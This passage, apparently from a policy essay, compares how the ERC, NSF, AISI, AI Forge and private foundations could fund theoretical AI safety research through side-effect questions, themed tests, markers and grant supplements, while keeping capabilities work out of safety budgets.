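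Funders can probably do a light version of this review well. They could ask every theory applicant one question about side effects and look closely only at projects that aim to improve training efficiency or scaling exponents. That should keep the most obvious capabilities research out of safety budgets, though funders still wouldn't know which theorems will be dangerous in ten years.

### Which funders can use which rule

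The ERC can't use the themed test, because its panels may judge only excellence. It could assign markers after making awards, or let an outside safety funder pay supplements to its theorists. If it chose markers, it should publish the reason for each one. In Horizon 2020, officials marked projects from open calls one by one and added them to the climate total later. The auditors told Science|Business that the total rose "without a specific indication where it comes from".

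The ERC is also part of Horizon Europe, so a question about capability side effects could go into the existing ethics review without affecting the scientific score. The next EU research program may soon provide an occasion to add one, because it may admit dual-use research (here, research with both civilian and military uses). ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026) reports that a group of universities wants strong safeguards if it does.

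The themed test suits programs with a mission, such as AISI's Alignment Project or AI Forge. AISI's reviewers already had to judge whether a proposal was relevant and actionable. A theorist can meet both criteria with a good explanation, but the test also requires a published prediction, which can turn out to be wrong. For AI Forge, the agencies have named a suitable failure, goal misgeneralization, so theorists would only have to supply the prediction and the experiment.

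NSF could use almost any of the rules, since it has run both theory and safety programs. The supplement has a practical advantage there because NSF's mathematicians could keep choosing which theory to fund. But if Congress or NSF cuts the mathematics programs deeply enough, few theory grants will be left to supplement, and the themed test may be the only way to keep funding some of the theorists most relevant to safety.

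A private foundation is free to set a themed test or pay supplements. It's also better placed than a government agency to back a few theorists who fail the test, because it doesn't have to defend each choice to a legislature. Foundations without the staff to judge difficult mathematics could pay supplements on NSF or ERC grants and rely on those agencies' review panels to pick the theorists. Open Philanthropy has shared costs with NSF once, for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.
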